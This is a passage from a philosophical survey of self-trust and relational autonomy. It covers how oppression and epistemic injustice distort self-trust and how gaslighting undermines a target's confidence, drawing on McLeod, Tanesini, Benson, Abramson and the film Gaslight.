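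In a 2012 paper, Jones built this responsiveness into her definition of trustworthiness. A trustworthy person, on this definition, treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what she is trusted to do. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, think this is nearly right, but they offer a counterexample. A neighbour trusts you to water her patio plants while she is away, but it rains so heavily that more water would harm them, so you leave them alone. You haven't done what she trusted you to do, but you haven't betrayed her either. Hinchman and Westlund conclude that a trustworthy person is faithful to the shared understanding of what the trust was for. The same applies to testimony. Ruth's sister trusts her to say what happened, but if Ruth doesn't remember, she lives up to that trust by saying so.

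The mechanism cannot work if Ruth doesn't know that anyone is relying on her, or if no amount of care would help. And if she mainly wants to keep her sister's good opinion, as Pettit supposes, she may be tempted to hide a mistake. Therapeutic trust, such as that of the parents who lend their teenager the car to make her more responsible, can also backfire. If a manager gives an anxious trainee an important client and she fails, she has one more reason to doubt herself. Distrust can also make a person less reliable. If nobody in Ruth's family ever acts on what she remembers, she has little reason to be careful about it, and their low opinion of her may become partly deserved.

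### Causal and constitutive claims

These are all causal claims. Kauppinen distinguishes three ways in which autonomy depends on others, and only the third is constitutive. First, children acquire the necessary capacities from the people who raise them. Second, adults need recognition to use these capacities. Third, some kinds of social standing are part of autonomy itself.

Axel Honneth writes about the second way. In *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice*, Anderson and Honneth (2009) start from liberalism's commitment to protecting autonomy and argue that autonomy requires self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, each supported by a different kind of relationship. Equal legal rights support a person's self-respect, because they show her that her reasons count as much as anyone's. Love and friendship support her self-trust, and a community that values what she does supports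 her self-esteem. Liberals who care about autonomy therefore have reason to protect these relationships as well as to leave people alone. Anderson and Honneth use "self-trust" mainly to mean openness to one's own feelings and impulses. This fits Anna's trouble better than Ruth's, though someone who cannot take her own unease seriously will also find it hard to notice that an argument has gone wrong.

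Kauppinen reads Honneth as making an empirical claim. On Honneth's view, recognition matters because of how it feels to the person who gets it. Kauppinen objects that this leaves out people who are dominated without experiencing it as domination. For example, a woman whose husband controls all their money but has always agreed to what she wanted may feel thoroughly respected, and she may trust her own judgment. But she can carry out her plans only as long as he keeps agreeing. Kauppinen therefore adds the third condition, that to be autonomous a person must be free from domination, marginalisation and emotional exclusion, because otherwise she lacks effective control over her life.

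In *A Relational Account of Intellectual Autonomy* (2019), Benjamin Elzinga extends the relational approach from action to belief. He argues that people need a form of epistemic confidence to govern their own beliefs, and that this confidence is relational. The first claim is easy to accept if confidence means being prepared to put forward and defend one's judgment, since Ruth can hardly govern her beliefs about last spring if she gives them up whenever her brother raises his voice. The second claim could be causal, meaning that Ruth's confidence needs other people's support, or constitutive, meaning that being confident already involves giving reasons to others and asking for theirs.

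Govier's position is causal, and so is Honneth's as Kauppinen reads it. Kauppinen himself, Oshana, Andrea Westlund and Paul Benson all defend constitutive claims about autonomy, and an abstract on PhilPapers describes one of Benson's later accounts as "constitutively relational". Even if autonomy requires self-trust, it does not follow that recognition is part of self-trust, because recognition could be part of autonomy without being part of everything autonomy requires.

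### Benson's misdiagnosed wife

Benson's best-known argument, from 1994, concerns a late nineteenth-century woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, concludes that she is hysterical and psychologically unstable, and treats her accordingly. She ends up helpless and disoriented, and stops thinking of herself as fit to run her life. Benson modelled the case on the 1944 film *Gaslight*, but the husband in the film deliberately deceives his wife, while the physician believes his diagnosis, as does the medical establishment of the day.

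She reasoned competently. A man she had good grounds to trust gave her an explanation that the experts of her time accepted, and she drew the obvious conclusion. She also did not resist the process, whereas many people would resist being hypnotised. So if autonomy required only reflecting competently and endorsing the results, she would still have it. Benson thinks she has lost it because she lacks a sense of her own worth, by which he means regarding herself as competent to answer for her conduct when others make demands that she would consider appropriate.

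Wald (2010), in *Barriers to Self-Rule*, agrees that the woman Benson describes has lost her autonomy but explains the loss differently. If the woman thought that she, like a table, had too low a moral status to answer anyone, she would also have to think that nobody could fairly demand an answer from her. But Benson's description requires her to accept these demands while feeling unworthy to meet them, which Wald finds incoherent. A simpler explanation is that she has stopped trusting herself, and Wald points out that Benson sometimes says this too. The woman believes she has a serious mental illness, and people who believe this naturally doubt their own conclusions. Wald's explanation seems better, although people who lose self-trust will often also lose the sense that they are worthy to answer others.

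Wald thinks a loss of self-trust undermines autonomy only if it affects many everyday decisions that the person thinks important and resists correction. A teenager who has just left home may doubt herself about almost everything, but she usually knows that she will get used to living away from home, and can set about doing so. The physician's wife has no such remedy, because the people she would ask for help are the ones who confirm the diagnosis.

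Allen denies that the case shows anything about a social component of freedom. He holds that someone acts freely if she would accept how her motive came about, provided she knew the facts relevant to how her own judgment works. The wife would not accept it if she knew that the diagnosis was false. A man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast was misinformed too, yet we don't think he acted unfreely. Allen explains the difference by saying that the forecast left the man's ability to deliberate intact, while the diagnosis made the wife unable to use hers. Benson replied in correspondence that she still had her deliberative skills. Allen grants that she can look after her personal needs, but she can no longer bring herself to decide whom to see.

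This invented case shows that sincere people can destroy someone's self-trust without either side making an obvious mistake in reasoning, though it cannot show how often this happens. The wife's self-distrust was reasonable given what she had heard, even though it did not match her actual competence. Benson, Wald and Allen can all agree that sincere people can do this, but that is again a causal point. The constitutive part of Benson's view comes from his definition of self-worth, which mentions other people's demands, and Wald and Allen can each describe the wife's loss without using that definition.

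### Being open to critics, and what it costs

Hinchman and Westlund explain why she could not easily have trusted her husband less. On Westlund's earlier account, a person governs herself only if she holds herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments she acts on. Her judgment about what she has reason to do may be wrong, and if she treats it as beyond correction, she is no longer responding to her reasons. Using other people only as reminders isn't enough. Hinchman and Westlund imagine a ruler who hires a secretary to tell him which laws he was planning to introduce. The secretary corrects the ruler's memory but never challenges his judgment from an independent point of view, so the ruler is as closed-minded as before.

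She therefore has to trust some critics, at least enough to reconsider when they object. Hinchman and Westlund propose that she trust by default and stop when she finds evidence of *un*trustworthiness. If she waited for evidence that critics were trustworthy, her own judgment would decide who was allowed to correct it, and a person with poor judgment would pick poor critics. Disagreement alone isn't evidence of untrustworthiness, but Hinchman and Westlund include a critic's own agenda among the warning signs. Ruth's brother has one, since he saves money if she gives way.

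This makes people easier to manipulate, and Hinchman and Westlund distinguish three ways in which it can go wrong:

- The person overlooks warning signs that were available to her. Her trust was unreasonable, and the fault lies in how she used her openness.
- There were no signs to notice, because the deceiver was too skilful. Her trust was reasonable but unlucky. Blackmailers similarly exploit people's ability to respond to threats, and nobody concludes that people would govern themselves better without that ability.
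- The manipulator damages her ability to recognise a warning sign at all.

They illustrate the third with a case from Mirja Pérez de Calleja, in which recruiters for the Islamic State radicalised young people online. The recruits entered the conversations because they took challenges to their views seriously, so they were not closed-minded. The recruiters then used conspiracy theories to turn them against family, friends and authorities, until they trusted only the recruiters. Pérez de Calleja blames the fear and anxiety that the recruiters created. Hinchman and Westlund think that fear does harm by undermining the capacity for reasonable trust. Either way, it makes little sense to ask whether the recruits ignored the evidence, since they could no longer tell what counted as evidence.

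A harder problem arises even when the other person is honest. Suppose Ruth asks her sister whether she might have misremembered, and her sister, who owes their brother money, is tempted to side with him but decides to be honest. Ruth did her best, but she seems to have got an honest answer by luck. If her autonomy depended on that luck, it would hardly be *self*-government. Hinchman and Westlund compare this to Edmund Gettier's cases in epistemology, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by accident. They answer that a trustworthy adviser also looks after the truster's ability to spot untrustworthiness, and brings up relevant evidence against herself. So the sister should mention the debt and explain why it hasn't influenced her. Ruth can then take the debt into account when deciding to trust her, and the trust succeeds *because* it is reasonable.

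This describes an honest adviser well, but it leaves Ruth dependent on whether her sister is one, which Hinchman and Westlund accept. It also applies awkwardly to Benson's physician. Unlike the exploiters in their three cases, he is sincere and has no selfish plan, but he leaves his wife as unable to judge him as the recruits were to judge their recruiters. On Hinchman and Westlund's view, he could still fall short if he never helped her consider whether a husband was the right person to diagnose his own wife. But they require only that he be concerned about such evidence, and a man who is sure of his diagnosis may not notice any.

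### The lone dissenter

Some people go on trusting themselves when nobody else does. Allen gives the example of Friedrich, who comes to see himself as a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich decided long ago to withdraw from society if the people around him ever became intolerable, and he doubts that anyone could understand this decision. But he can still compare his conduct with his own ideals. Allen concludes that Friedrich acts freely, and that freedom has no social component. Allen also mentions Frederick Douglass, who fought back against his master, and the slaves who escaped along the Underground Railroad.

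These examples barely weaken the causal claim. Friedrich made his plan while he still lived among people, and he must have learned from someone how to think about such things. The Underground Railroad was a network of people who helped one another, so those who used it had lost their masters' recognition but not everyone's. Self-trust can presumably last long after recognition ends.

A constitutive theorist has to say more. Hinchman and Westlund require a person to be open to *potential* critics who deserve her trust, but these critics need not belong to her community. Benson's definition similarly refers to demands that others *might* appropriately make. Friedrich could meet both conditions if he would listen to a fair critic who happened to pass his hut. This reply works but makes the constitutive claim much weaker, because a person can be open to possible critics on her own. If a drug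 restored Lee's old attitudes overnight, she could satisfy this condition no matter how the clinic continued to treat her.

Allen admits that his view conflicts with an argument of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. If Friedrich alone decides whether he has lived up to his standards, then whatever seems right to him is right, and he has no standard to live up to. Allen replies that Friedrich follows his rule if he applies it to the present case as he would have if asked about that case when he adopted the rule. But Friedrich might have made the same mistake then as now, and in his hut he would never find out. So he may well keep his self-trust without anyone's recognition, but he has few ways to find out whether he deserves it.

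### Do constitutive accounts deny autonomy to oppressed people?

Oshana and Kauppinen can't use the reply about potential critics, because they require actual power or standing. Uma Narayan's work on the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India, shows why some feminists object to this requirement. These women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them. Narayan warns against treating women in such positions as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would call a choice autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious mental impairment or outright coercion. The worry is partly practical, because people who think a woman's choices are not her own may feel entitled to overrule them.

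Oshana can answer that she is describing the women's circumstances, not their minds. Someone who says that a medieval serf lacked autonomy, however wise and sure of his own judgment he was, is criticizing serfdom. Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers, who hold causal views, soften the verdict differently, by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Meyers thinks that an oppressive upbringing can narrow a girl's view of what to do with her life while leaving her quite able to decide particular matters for herself.

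Westlund's solution is to look at how a woman holds her commitments. Of two women who accept a subordinate role on religious grounds, one is willing to engage with other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The opposite objection is that this test is too generous. Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She might defend these standards fluently against any critic because she has absorbed them so well.

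Oshana's answer works because it separates autonomy from what goes on in a person's mind, which is also why it can't be applied to self-trust. The serf who was sure of his own judgment trusted himself, although almost nobody with power over him cared what he thought. If recognition were part of self-trust, we would have to say he was wrong to believe he trusted himself, whatever he thought, felt or was prepared to rely on.

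## How oppression distorts self-trust

A serf who stayed sure of his own judgment was probably unusual. If people learn how much to trust themselves partly from how others respond to them, then responses that depend on a speaker's sex, class or colour will mislead her about her competence. Jones's 2012 paper on the politics of intellectual self-trust centres on this problem.

She argues that unjust social relations cause epistemic injustice, such as prejudiced disbelief, and that people who suffer it come to trust themselves less. The same relations give privileged people too much self-trust, which keeps the injustice going and further lowers the self-trust of the people it disadvantages.

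Her account of self-trust suggests how this could work. Suppose an engineer with the excessive self-trust Jones describes has said that a pump is in good condition, and a junior colleague tells him that it rattles under load. He doesn't treat her report as a reason to check again, and concludes that she misheard. She takes his dismissal as a reason to doubt her hearing. The next time she notices a fault, she begins with "I'm probably wrong about this", and her listeners assume from her hesitation that she doesn't know. Even a listener with no prejudice then has some reason to doubt her, since people who sound unsure often are, so the process can continue without the prejudice that may have started it.

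Her self-distrust may also continue after she learns that it was unwarranted because, as Jones says, habits of self-trust change slowly. If someone tests the pump and it rattles, the junior engineer may think better of her hearing but still apologise for her next report.

People can also lose self-trust without anyone rejecting what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts a person needs to make sense of an important part of her experience. Anna may be an example. Nobody disbelieved her about her grief after an early miscarriage, because she could hardly put it into words.

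### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Clara and Tom each make 100 statements, 80 of them true. Clara's listeners accept half of her true statements and none of her false ones, for a total of 40. Tom's listeners accept all of his true statements and half of his false ones, for a total of 90. If both treat acceptance as a measure of competence, Clara will underestimate her accuracy by 40 percentage points and Tom will overestimate his by 10.

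Few people would draw the inference so crudely. But Clara would also struggle to meet Jones's standard of calibration, because she has to tell good reasons to reconsider from spurious ones. Her listeners reject sixty of her statements, of which forty were true. If she gives way every time, she will abandon forty true beliefs, and if she decides that her listeners are prejudiced and ignores them all, she will keep twenty false ones. Tom's listeners reject only ten of his statements, all of them false, so he would do well to heed every objection. But he never hears about his other ten mistakes, and he gets little practice in being corrected.

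Now suppose Clara starts to hedge, and her listeners therefore accept only a quarter of her true statements. Her acceptance rate falls from 40% to 20%, although she is right as often as before. If she also keeps half of her thoughts to herself, chosen at random, her listeners will accept only ten of the eighty truths she could have told.

The example leaves out direct checks. An engineer can run the pump to see whether she was right, so Clara needs her listeners' verdict only when she has no other way to find out. But direct checks may help less than one would expect. McLeod observes that someone who has learned to expect little of herself may dismiss her successes as flukes and wait for somebody to expose her as a fake.

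McLeod also points out that people usually discover misplaced trust sooner than misplaced distrust. If Clara wrongly trusts her hearing, she is embarrassed when the pump turns out to be fine, but if she wrongly distrusts it and says nothing, she may never learn that she was right. Too little self-trust should therefore be harder to correct than too much, except in people like Tom, whose listeners overlook half his mistakes.

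### Janet and Lee

Janet, one of the women whose miscarriages McLeod discusses, had charted her cycle carefully in order to conceive. Her doctor accepted the charts as evidence that she was pregnant. When she began to bleed, he examined her and questioned whether she had ever been pregnant, adding that he had believed it because she told him so. Janet started to doubt her knowledge of her own body, wondered whether the episode had been hysteria, and felt guilty because she thought she had misled him. An ultrasound later confirmed that she had been pregnant.

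According to McLeod, Janet doubted both her expertise and her motives, because she suspected that wanting a baby so much had made her misread the evidence. McLeod attributes much of Janet's doubt about her expertise to a social norm that ranks technical evidence above bodily experience, which Janet herself recognised.

Prejudice explains only part of Janet's case. She had taken two pregnancy tests, and both were negative. Such tests can be unreliable early on, but they gave both her and her doctor a reason to wonder. They do not explain why she thought of hysteria, because a negative test suggests only that a woman has made a mistake. The idea that she is hysterical comes from an old stereotype about women, which also misled the physician in Benson's example.

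Lee, a patient in an infertility programme, faced a different kind of pressure. The programme used a team approach, so patients could not know who would examine them, and Lee felt like a number in a blood work report. After staff labelled her a problem, she became ashamed of what she called her sensitivity and worried that they might abandon her. In the operating room, she counted eight people where she had expected three. She looked to her physician for help, but he defended the staff. She later wished she had left, but McLeod notes that leaving would have given them further reason to think of her as a problem patient. If staff treat each objection as evidence of a patient's character, she can hardly shed the label by objecting.

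The staff also missed that Lee had a chronic inflammation of the urethra, which she could have told them. If anyone had warned her that she would be catheterised, she would have taken medicine beforehand. Instead, she woke up with searing pain and realised that somebody had already done it.

The more Lee felt like an object, the less certain she was of what she needed and deserved, though much of what happened to her did not involve anyone disbelieving her. McLeod explains this with Sandra Lee Bartky's view that objectification reduces a person to parts of her that are not essential to being a person, such as her reproductive organs, and so estranges her from the parts that are essential. If this is right, clinic staff could believe everything patients say and still damage their self-trust by the way they handle the patients' bodies.

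Janet's story comes from a published collection about miscarriage, in which many women report that their doctors doubted they had been pregnant. The collection shows that the experience is recognisable, but not what proportion of patients have it. *Social Exclusion, Epistemic Injustice and Intellectual Self-Trust* (Leefmann, 2021) discusses how social exclusion in health care more generally can harm people as knowers.

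### When self-distrust is justified

Janet's doubts were partly reasonable, so a theory has to distinguish justified self-distrust from the kind that oppression merely instils. McLeod proposes that self-trust and self-distrust are justified when reliable processes form and sustain them. A process is reliable if it tends to represent a person's competence and integrity accurately. A justified attitude may still be inaccurate on a particular occasion, and McLeod calls an attitude well-grounded if it is accurate on that occasion.

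On this view, a person can be justified in trusting someone without being able to explain why. McLeod thinks demanding an explanation would be unreasonable, because nobody could list all the past experience that bears on whether to trust someone, and people weigh much of it unconsciously.

McLeod argues that the relevant processes are partly social, because introspection alone cannot reveal self-deception. In her example, Rhonda says that she is heterosexual, but she constantly flirts with lesbians and is visibly attracted only to women. Candid friends would ask her about this, while homophobic friends might notice and say nothing, or encourage her to keep thinking of herself as heterosexual. Rhonda could introspect just as carefully with either group, but she would be much more likely to discover the truth with candid friends. McLeod adds that feedback can also come from books and films,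 which can make people aware of the norms that shape their judgments.

Her main example is Eve, a pregnant woman who distrusts her ability to make sound moral decisions about her prenatal care. Whenever her obstetrician offers her a choice, she asks what he would do and then does it. Whether her self-distrust is justified depends on the feedback that shaped it, while whether it is well-grounded depends on how well she actually judges:

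| Feedback about Eve's judgment | Eve judges well | Eve judges badly |
|---|---|---|
| Usually reliable | Justified but not well-grounded: for instance, her partner is manipulating what she sees on this occasion | Justified and well-grounded |
| Unreliable | Neither: people around her assume that women judge badly, and she believes them | Well-grounded but not justified: people assumed this about her as a woman, and so she never learned to judge well |

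The bottom right case shows that Eve's self-distrust can be accurate even though its origins are unfair. She is right to doubt herself, but only because other people's prejudice kept her from developing the ability she lacks. McLeod goes further and accepts that sexist feedback could be reliable if sexism had stunted the judgment of most women. Eve's self-distrust would then be justified as well as accurate. This follows from defining justification by reliability, so calling a woman's self-distrust justified does not defend how she came to have it.

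The top left case is less secure. McLeod calls Eve's self-distrust justified there because the processes behind it normally work, but one could equally say that they are unreliable whenever somebody is manipulating her. Epistemologists have long objected that theories of this type have no non-arbitrary way to choose the conditions under which a process must work. McLeod does not claim to answer this objection fully, but she insists that any answer must take a person's social position into account. For example, teachers may encourage male students' analytical abilities and discourage those of equally able women. If all the students listen to their teachers, the men will form a more accurate view of their abilities than the women will, even though they all relied on the same process.

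By this test, the self-distrust of the misdiagnosed wife in Benson's example was probably unjustified, because the doctors of her day were unreliable judges of women like her. McLeod is assessing the whole process that produced the wife's attitude, including the doctors' part in it, so this verdict need not be a criticism of the wife, who reasoned sensibly from what she had heard.

Privileged people may have good reason to distrust themselves too. McLeod considers whether she, a middle-class white woman, can trust herself to understand what life is like for a poor black woman. If her society is racist and divided by class, she may not see most of the arrangements that protect her privilege. She would then have good reason to doubt her first impressions, and Tom would have similar reasons to doubt his acceptance rate.

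### How justified self-distrust can still harm autonomy

McLeod accepts that justified self-distrust sometimes protects autonomy, as it might when a person who keeps choosing bad partners distrusts her next infatuation. McLeod assesses autonomy over a long period, so a few bad decisions or days of self-doubt make little difference, unless one decision has very serious consequences, as Lee's decision to enter the programme did. But in McLeod's view, someone who distrusts herself most of the time cannot be autonomous, even if all her doubts are justified.

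McLeod thinks oppression makes this more likely, both by depriving people of skills and by putting them in double binds, where every available option harms them. For example, a woman who learns she is infertile may have to choose between treatment that is hard on her body and emotions and a childlessness that other people will say she chose. She argues that because double binds are hard to escape with one's integrity intact, people in them are often justified in doubting that they will manage it.

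Lois, another infertility patient, had to drop out of a treatment cycle because she ovulated before doctors could collect her eggs. She cried all the way home and decided never to go back, but about two days later she changed her mind. McLeod suggests that Lois could not trust herself to act on a decision to stop, because stopping would have implied that she had chosen to be childless. But Lois may simply have been exhausted when she decided to stop, and later remembered how much she wanted a child. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to know whether she still thought she ought to stop.

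It is also unclear how much of the harm in such cases comes from self-distrust and how much from the bind. Suppose two women face the same two bad options, and only the first trusts her judgment. The first can at least decide which option is less bad for her and keep to her decision, while the second drifts or does whatever her physician suggests. Self-distrust therefore makes things worse, but regaining self-trust would not give the second woman better options.

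Some people who look thoroughly autonomous also fall short of McLeod's standard. McLeod says a privileged man who reaches his goals mostly through his privilege is only minimally self-directed. He may well trust himself a great deal because he has never had a setback, but his success is poor evidence that he can direct his own life.

### Tanesini on confidence, arrogance, timidity and servility

Jones describes distorted self-trust mainly as too much or too little. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, distinguishes four forms of self-trust. Confident people hold to their views but will reconsider them, and they admit their limitations. Arrogant people are opinionated and pay little attention to criticism. Timid people are unsure what they think and will not defend an opinion even when pressed into giving one. Servile people also give up their views easily, but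 they uncritically adopt other people's. If Ruth were timid, she would stop having an opinion about what her brother said last spring, whereas if she were servile, she would come to believe his version.

Tanesini thinks self-trust consists of relying on one's faculties, being confident in one's willpower, and tending to feel certain of what one's faculties deliver. She includes the feeling of certainty because an inquiry has to stop somewhere. If a person had to deliberate about whether she had enough evidence, she would have to deliberate about whether that deliberation was sufficient, and so on. In practice, people stop when they feel sure. A traveller who keeps checking for her passport lacks this feeling.

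Such feelings are useful but easily distorted. Even the size of the type can affect how true a sentence feels. Familiar claims feel truer because they are easier to process, so a remark Ruth has heard since childhood, such as that she always gets things wrong, may feel true to her long after she has found good evidence against it. Oppressive stereotypes would feel truer for the same reason, since people hear them more often than most remarks about themselves.

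According to Tanesini, each form of self-trust comes from a corresponding form of self-esteem. People with secure self-esteem can concentrate on finding the truth, while people with distorted forms concentrate on their own vulnerability. This includes arrogant people, who use certainty to protect themselves. *Intellectual Servility and Timidity* (Tanesini 2018) traces servility to damaged self-esteem, which often follows repeated humiliation. A servile person has strong, mostly negative attitudes to her own intellect. These attitudes serve a social purpose, presumably by helping her get on with people who expect her to defer.

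In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini argues that oppression encourages arrogance and narcissism in the privileged, and servility and timidity in the people they dominate. Jones agrees about who ends up with too much self-trust and who ends up with too little, but explains it differently. Tom trusts himself too much because his listeners are too generous, and he might improve if they told him about all his mistakes. An arrogant man who is protecting himself might take the same corrections as a threat and become more stubborn. Both types probably exist, and a man's response to criticism would help show which he is. Tanesini describes her remarks about how common the different types are as anecdotal.

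### Does this treat oppressed people as damaged?

One might object that these theories insult the people they are meant to defend by describing them as servile, timid or lacking in autonomy. Anyone who wants to make decisions for oppressed people could use such descriptions to justify doing so.

McLeod makes a similar complaint about earlier theories of autonomy. Their standard examples of people who lack it are neurotics, people who never organise their lives, and people who do not care which of their desires they act on. Apart from obvious coercion and rarities such as hypnosis, these theories place the causes within the person. McLeod instead describes a social pathology and places the fault in the person's surroundings. This settles who is to blame, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the person is still injured even if someone else caused the injury, as in the version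 of Eve's case where she really does judge badly.

Theories of how oppression erodes self-trust do not apply to everyone who is oppressed. McLeod, following Susan Sherwin, holds that people vary greatly in how far they absorb oppressive norms, and she notes that some black and aboriginal people live in proud communities that foster the skills autonomy requires. People may also speak hesitantly without distrusting themselves, as the student might, so the cycle of hesitation and disbelief could continue for years without any loss of self-trust.

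Tanesini describes a harm that requires no damage to the person. For Tanesini, intellectual autonomy requires only the ability to assess the reasons for and against one's beliefs, which a person could have without any contact with others. But to serve as an informant, someone whose word others can take, she also needs them to recognise this ability. If they do not, they may still use her as a source of information, as they would a thermometer. Lee's physicians could learn a lot from her blood while paying little attention to what she said. Her ability to judge might have been intact throughout, in which case the failure was entirely theirs.

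Tanesini's vocabulary is harder to defend, since calling servility a vice seems to blame people for the effects of their humiliation. She could reply that a vice, in this sense, is a trait that makes someone worse at finding things out, whoever caused it. That use of the word is coherent, but it may not comfort someone who has been called servile.

The practical worry was that other people might take over a self-distrustful person's decisions. In a review of McLeod's book, Constance Perry reads McLeod as opposing this, since McLeod wants health professionals to correct patients' false beliefs and guide them through a decision in a way that builds their self-trust. McLeod can consistently hold that a patient lacks full autonomy and that no one else may choose for her. Likewise, Ruth's sister might think that Ruth dropped the argument with their brother because she doubted herself too much,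 but still let Ruth decide whether to reopen it.

Perry also criticises McLeod for portraying assisted reproduction and prenatal testing as almost always oppressive and harmful to women. She thinks McLeod's conclusions survive this bias, but the bias makes the original objection harder to answer. If a theory assumes that infertility treatment is oppressive, a woman who is glad she had it will seem to have absorbed a harmful norm, and her own account will count for less than it should.

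## How gaslighting undermines its target's self-trust

The physician in Benson's example destroyed his wife's self-trust while trying to treat her. Benson adapted the example from a story in which the husband does this on purpose, Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, which George Cukor filmed in 1944. The term "gaslighting" comes from the title and means getting a person, whom philosophers usually call the target, to doubt her own basic ability to perceive, remember or judge. Psychoanalysts were writing about gaslighting by the late 1960s, but the word took decades to become common. Kirk-Giannini notes in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* that Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2022, after searches for it rose 1,740 percent.

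### Paula and Pat

In Cukor's film, Gregory murdered Paula's aunt, a famous opera singer, when Paula was a girl. He wanted the aunt's jewels but failed to find them. He has since married Paula and persuaded her to live in the aunt's London house, where he searches the attic while she thinks he is out on business. He wants her to believe she is mad so that he can have her committed and search undisturbed.

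He mostly uses small household objects. He hides his pocket watch in her handbag, remarks that it is missing, and then finds it there. He moves a painting and convinces her that she moved it. He gives her a brooch, which disappears, and he forgives her for losing it. She reads him a letter addressed to her aunt, and he later claims it never existed. At first Paula swears she did none of the things he accuses her of, but eventually she says, "I suppose I must have."

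When Gregory lights the attic, the lamps in the rest of the house dim without his realising it. The London Review of Books' *I suppose I must have* points out that this is the only part of Paula's ordeal he did not intend, and that it gives him away once a detective works out the cause. Until then it makes things worse for her, because when she mentions the dim lights and the footsteps overhead, Gregory tells her she is imagining them.

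The other standard case, from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, is subtler. Pat is a golfer who has narrowly lost a tournament, partly because her fiancé Collier was unsupportive. He suggests bringing the wedding forward and tells her she has worked long enough. She says she feels like a flop he is rescuing, and would rather wait. He asks why she doesn't let him take charge. When she insists on time to think it over, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

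Kate Abramson discusses this scene at length in her 2014 paper *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*, which is the starting point for most later philosophers. In her book *On Gaslighting* (2024), she returns to the film that gave gaslighting its name. She calls Gregory a caricature and says that even the people most like him seldom consciously set out to drive anyone mad. Collier is certainly more ordinary than Gregory. But one could reasonably say that he is only patronising and pushy, since he never tells Pat that her memory or reasoning has failed, and she keeps insisting that she has to be in charge of herself. Whether he is gaslighting her depends on what gaslighting is.

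### From trust to dependence

Gregory already has Paula's trust. She takes his word about the watch because he is her husband and she has no reason to think he would lie about it. If a stranger accused her of hiding his watch, she would probably not believe him.

He then contradicts something she was sure of, such as having read him a letter. A contradiction alone leaves open which of them is wrong, so he also tells her that she is overtired and her memory isn't working properly. This explanation does more damage than the contradiction. Paula could respond to a mistake about one letter by being more careful about letters, but if her memory is failing, she also has reason to doubt what she remembers about the painting and the brooch, and her protests may look like symptoms. Lee was in a similar position at the clinic, where objecting to the staff confirmed that she was a problem patient.

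Gregory supports his explanation with fabricated evidence, whereas Collier relies on the possibility that he will lose interest in Pat. A gaslighter can also combine the two. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* recounts the experience of "Selah", whose husband questioned her sanity for years. He told her she needed medication, and once called a mental health crisis team to the house, claiming she was suicidal. After she left him and rented her own apartment, he broke in while she was at work, and when she came home he asked what they were having for dinner. He made subtle threats and would not let her go out for groceries. It is hard to tell how much of his power over her that evening came from her self-doubt and how much from her fear.

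He had also told Selah that her family thought she was unstable. If she believed him, she had less reason to ask them for a second opinion. In the film, Gregory isolates Paula by leading the people around her to think, as she does, that she is hiding and stealing objects. *Gaslighting by Crowd* (Adkins, 2019) uses the film to argue that gaslighting relies on such reinforcement from outside, particularly in public places like work. *Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli, 2023) also treats cutting a target off from her wider community as an effective strategy, and adds that bystanders can either help the gaslighter or help the target regain her standing. The detective helps Paula regain hers when he takes the dimming lights seriously.

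Someone who can't rely on her own perception and memory has to ask somebody else what is going on. If Paula has no one else to ask, she will ask Gregory. She then gets less practice in judging for herself and fewer chances to find out that she judges well. Kirk-Giannini says this disables her as an independent person, because she can no longer tell what is real from what she has imagined.

Gaslighting usually takes time. Kosmos Journal's *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* calls it a process rather than an incident. But gaslighters may skip steps or take them in a different order. Collier, for example, fabricates nothing, and low spirits after the tournament have already weakened Pat's self-trust somewhat.

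### Demands backed by threats

Abramson thinks that gaslighters cannot tolerate even the possibility of disagreement from certain people, usually those close to them. For a man who gaslights his wife, winning one argument isn't enough, because she may disagree with him again next week. So he tries to undermine her until, in a phrase of Abramson's that Spear quotes, she has "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree".

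On Abramson's account, a gaslighter undermines his target's self-trust by demanding that she see things his way and threatening her, openly or not, if she refuses. He says things like "that's crazy" and "don't be paranoid" without offering evidence or inviting any. If she answers with evidence, he ignores it and attacks her abilities or motives more broadly. For example, Collier demands that Pat accept either that she isn't seeing her situation properly or that she doesn't need to, since he can. The threat is that he may leave her. Gaslighters can also exploit the target's love for them, or the lack of confidence that many women acquire from their upbringing.

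Abramson argues that a gaslighter wants his target to have no credibility left for anyone to assess. She concludes that gaslighting isn't primarily about whose word to believe, because a request to take his word for it would not explain why the gaslighter also threatens his target. For the same reason, she thinks it misleading to classify gaslighting as testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for prejudiced disbelief.

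However, a threat gives someone a reason to act, but not obviously a reason to believe. If Collier will leave unless Pat gives up golf, she may decide to give it up. She still has no evidence that she judges badly, and she could say she agrees with him while privately thinking him a bully. Spear (2019) raises a version of this objection in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*. The target is supposed to change her mind about herself, and Abramson does not explain why ordinary reasons, such as evidence and the word of a trusted person, could not be what persuades her.

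Threats can affect belief indirectly, though. Spear suggests they cloud the target's assessment of the gaslighter and of the reasons he gives. McLeod's idea that emotions direct attention helps explain how. If Pat dreads losing Collier, she may dwell on every sign that he is right and give little thought to signs that he is being selfish. She could then sincerely come to share his view, although the threat gave her no evidence for it.

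### Why the gaslighter needs her trust

Spear accepts most of what Abramson says about the gaslighter's aims, but thinks she pays too little attention to the target's reasoning. The gaslighter wants his target to accept the general claim that she should not trust herself, and usually a particular claim as well, such as that she moved the painting or should marry him now. Once she accepts the general claim, he can use it as a premise in arguing for other particular claims.

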